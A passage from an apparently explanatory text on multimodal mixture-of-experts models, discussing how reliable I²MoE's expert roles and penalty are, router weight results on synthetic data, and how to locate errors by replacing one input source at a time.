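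The size of the improvement is uncertain. On app screens, the comprehensiveness gap with roles and penalty had a standard deviation of 11.4 over three runs. Kim and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength from 18 values, partly by how much it improved comprehensiveness on validation data, while the version without the penalty had no comparable tuning. It is also unclear whether the penalty needs roles to work. In the table, the penalty helped little without roles, but in another mixture without roles it raised the gap from 20.2 to 29.0.

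Kim and colleagues checked the experts' roles using artificial data from two sources, where they knew which kind of information determined the answer. The table shows the average weight the router gave to the expert that should have handled that kind of information. Equal weighting across the four experts would give each 25 per cent.

| Information that determines the answer | Roles | Roles and penalty |
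|---|---|---|
| Unique to the first source | 31% | 42% |
| Unique to the second source | 22% | 33% |
| Shared by both | 26% | 40% |
| Present only in combination | 16% | 27% |

Without the penalty, the names were almost useless for predicting which expert the router would weight most heavily. Even with the penalty, the router in every case gave most of the weight to experts with the wrong role.

### Locating errors by kind of data

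Knowing which kind of data a module handles can reveal faults that don't show up in overall figures. In LIMoE, the total load looked almost perfectly balanced while words went unprocessed, and counting words and patches separately revealed the problem. When experts are reserved for one kind of data, a patch can never be routed to a text expert, so the routing-error test described earlier only has to compare experts within one pool.

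An engineer can also locate a fault by replacing one source and keeping the others. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a red mug, asked its colour, and outputs "blue". If it answers correctly when a written description replaces the photograph, it can interpret the question and name the colour, so the fault lies in how it processes the image or passes that information on.

This test does not show which weights to repair. In a Mixture-of-Transformers, the image weights might have represented the colour wrongly, or the text weights might have produced a query that missed the relevant image patches. Each attention layer combines information from image and text tokens, so a module that processes only one type of token can still use information from the other.

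Some errors arise when a network combines different kinds of data. If someone says "great, another meeting" in a flat voice, a network can recognise the words and the tone correctly and still miss the sarcasm. Replacing either the words or the recording might correct the answer, although neither was misread. In I²MoE, the expert for combinations is meant to handle such cases, but the router may give most of the weight to other experts, as it did in the artificial test.
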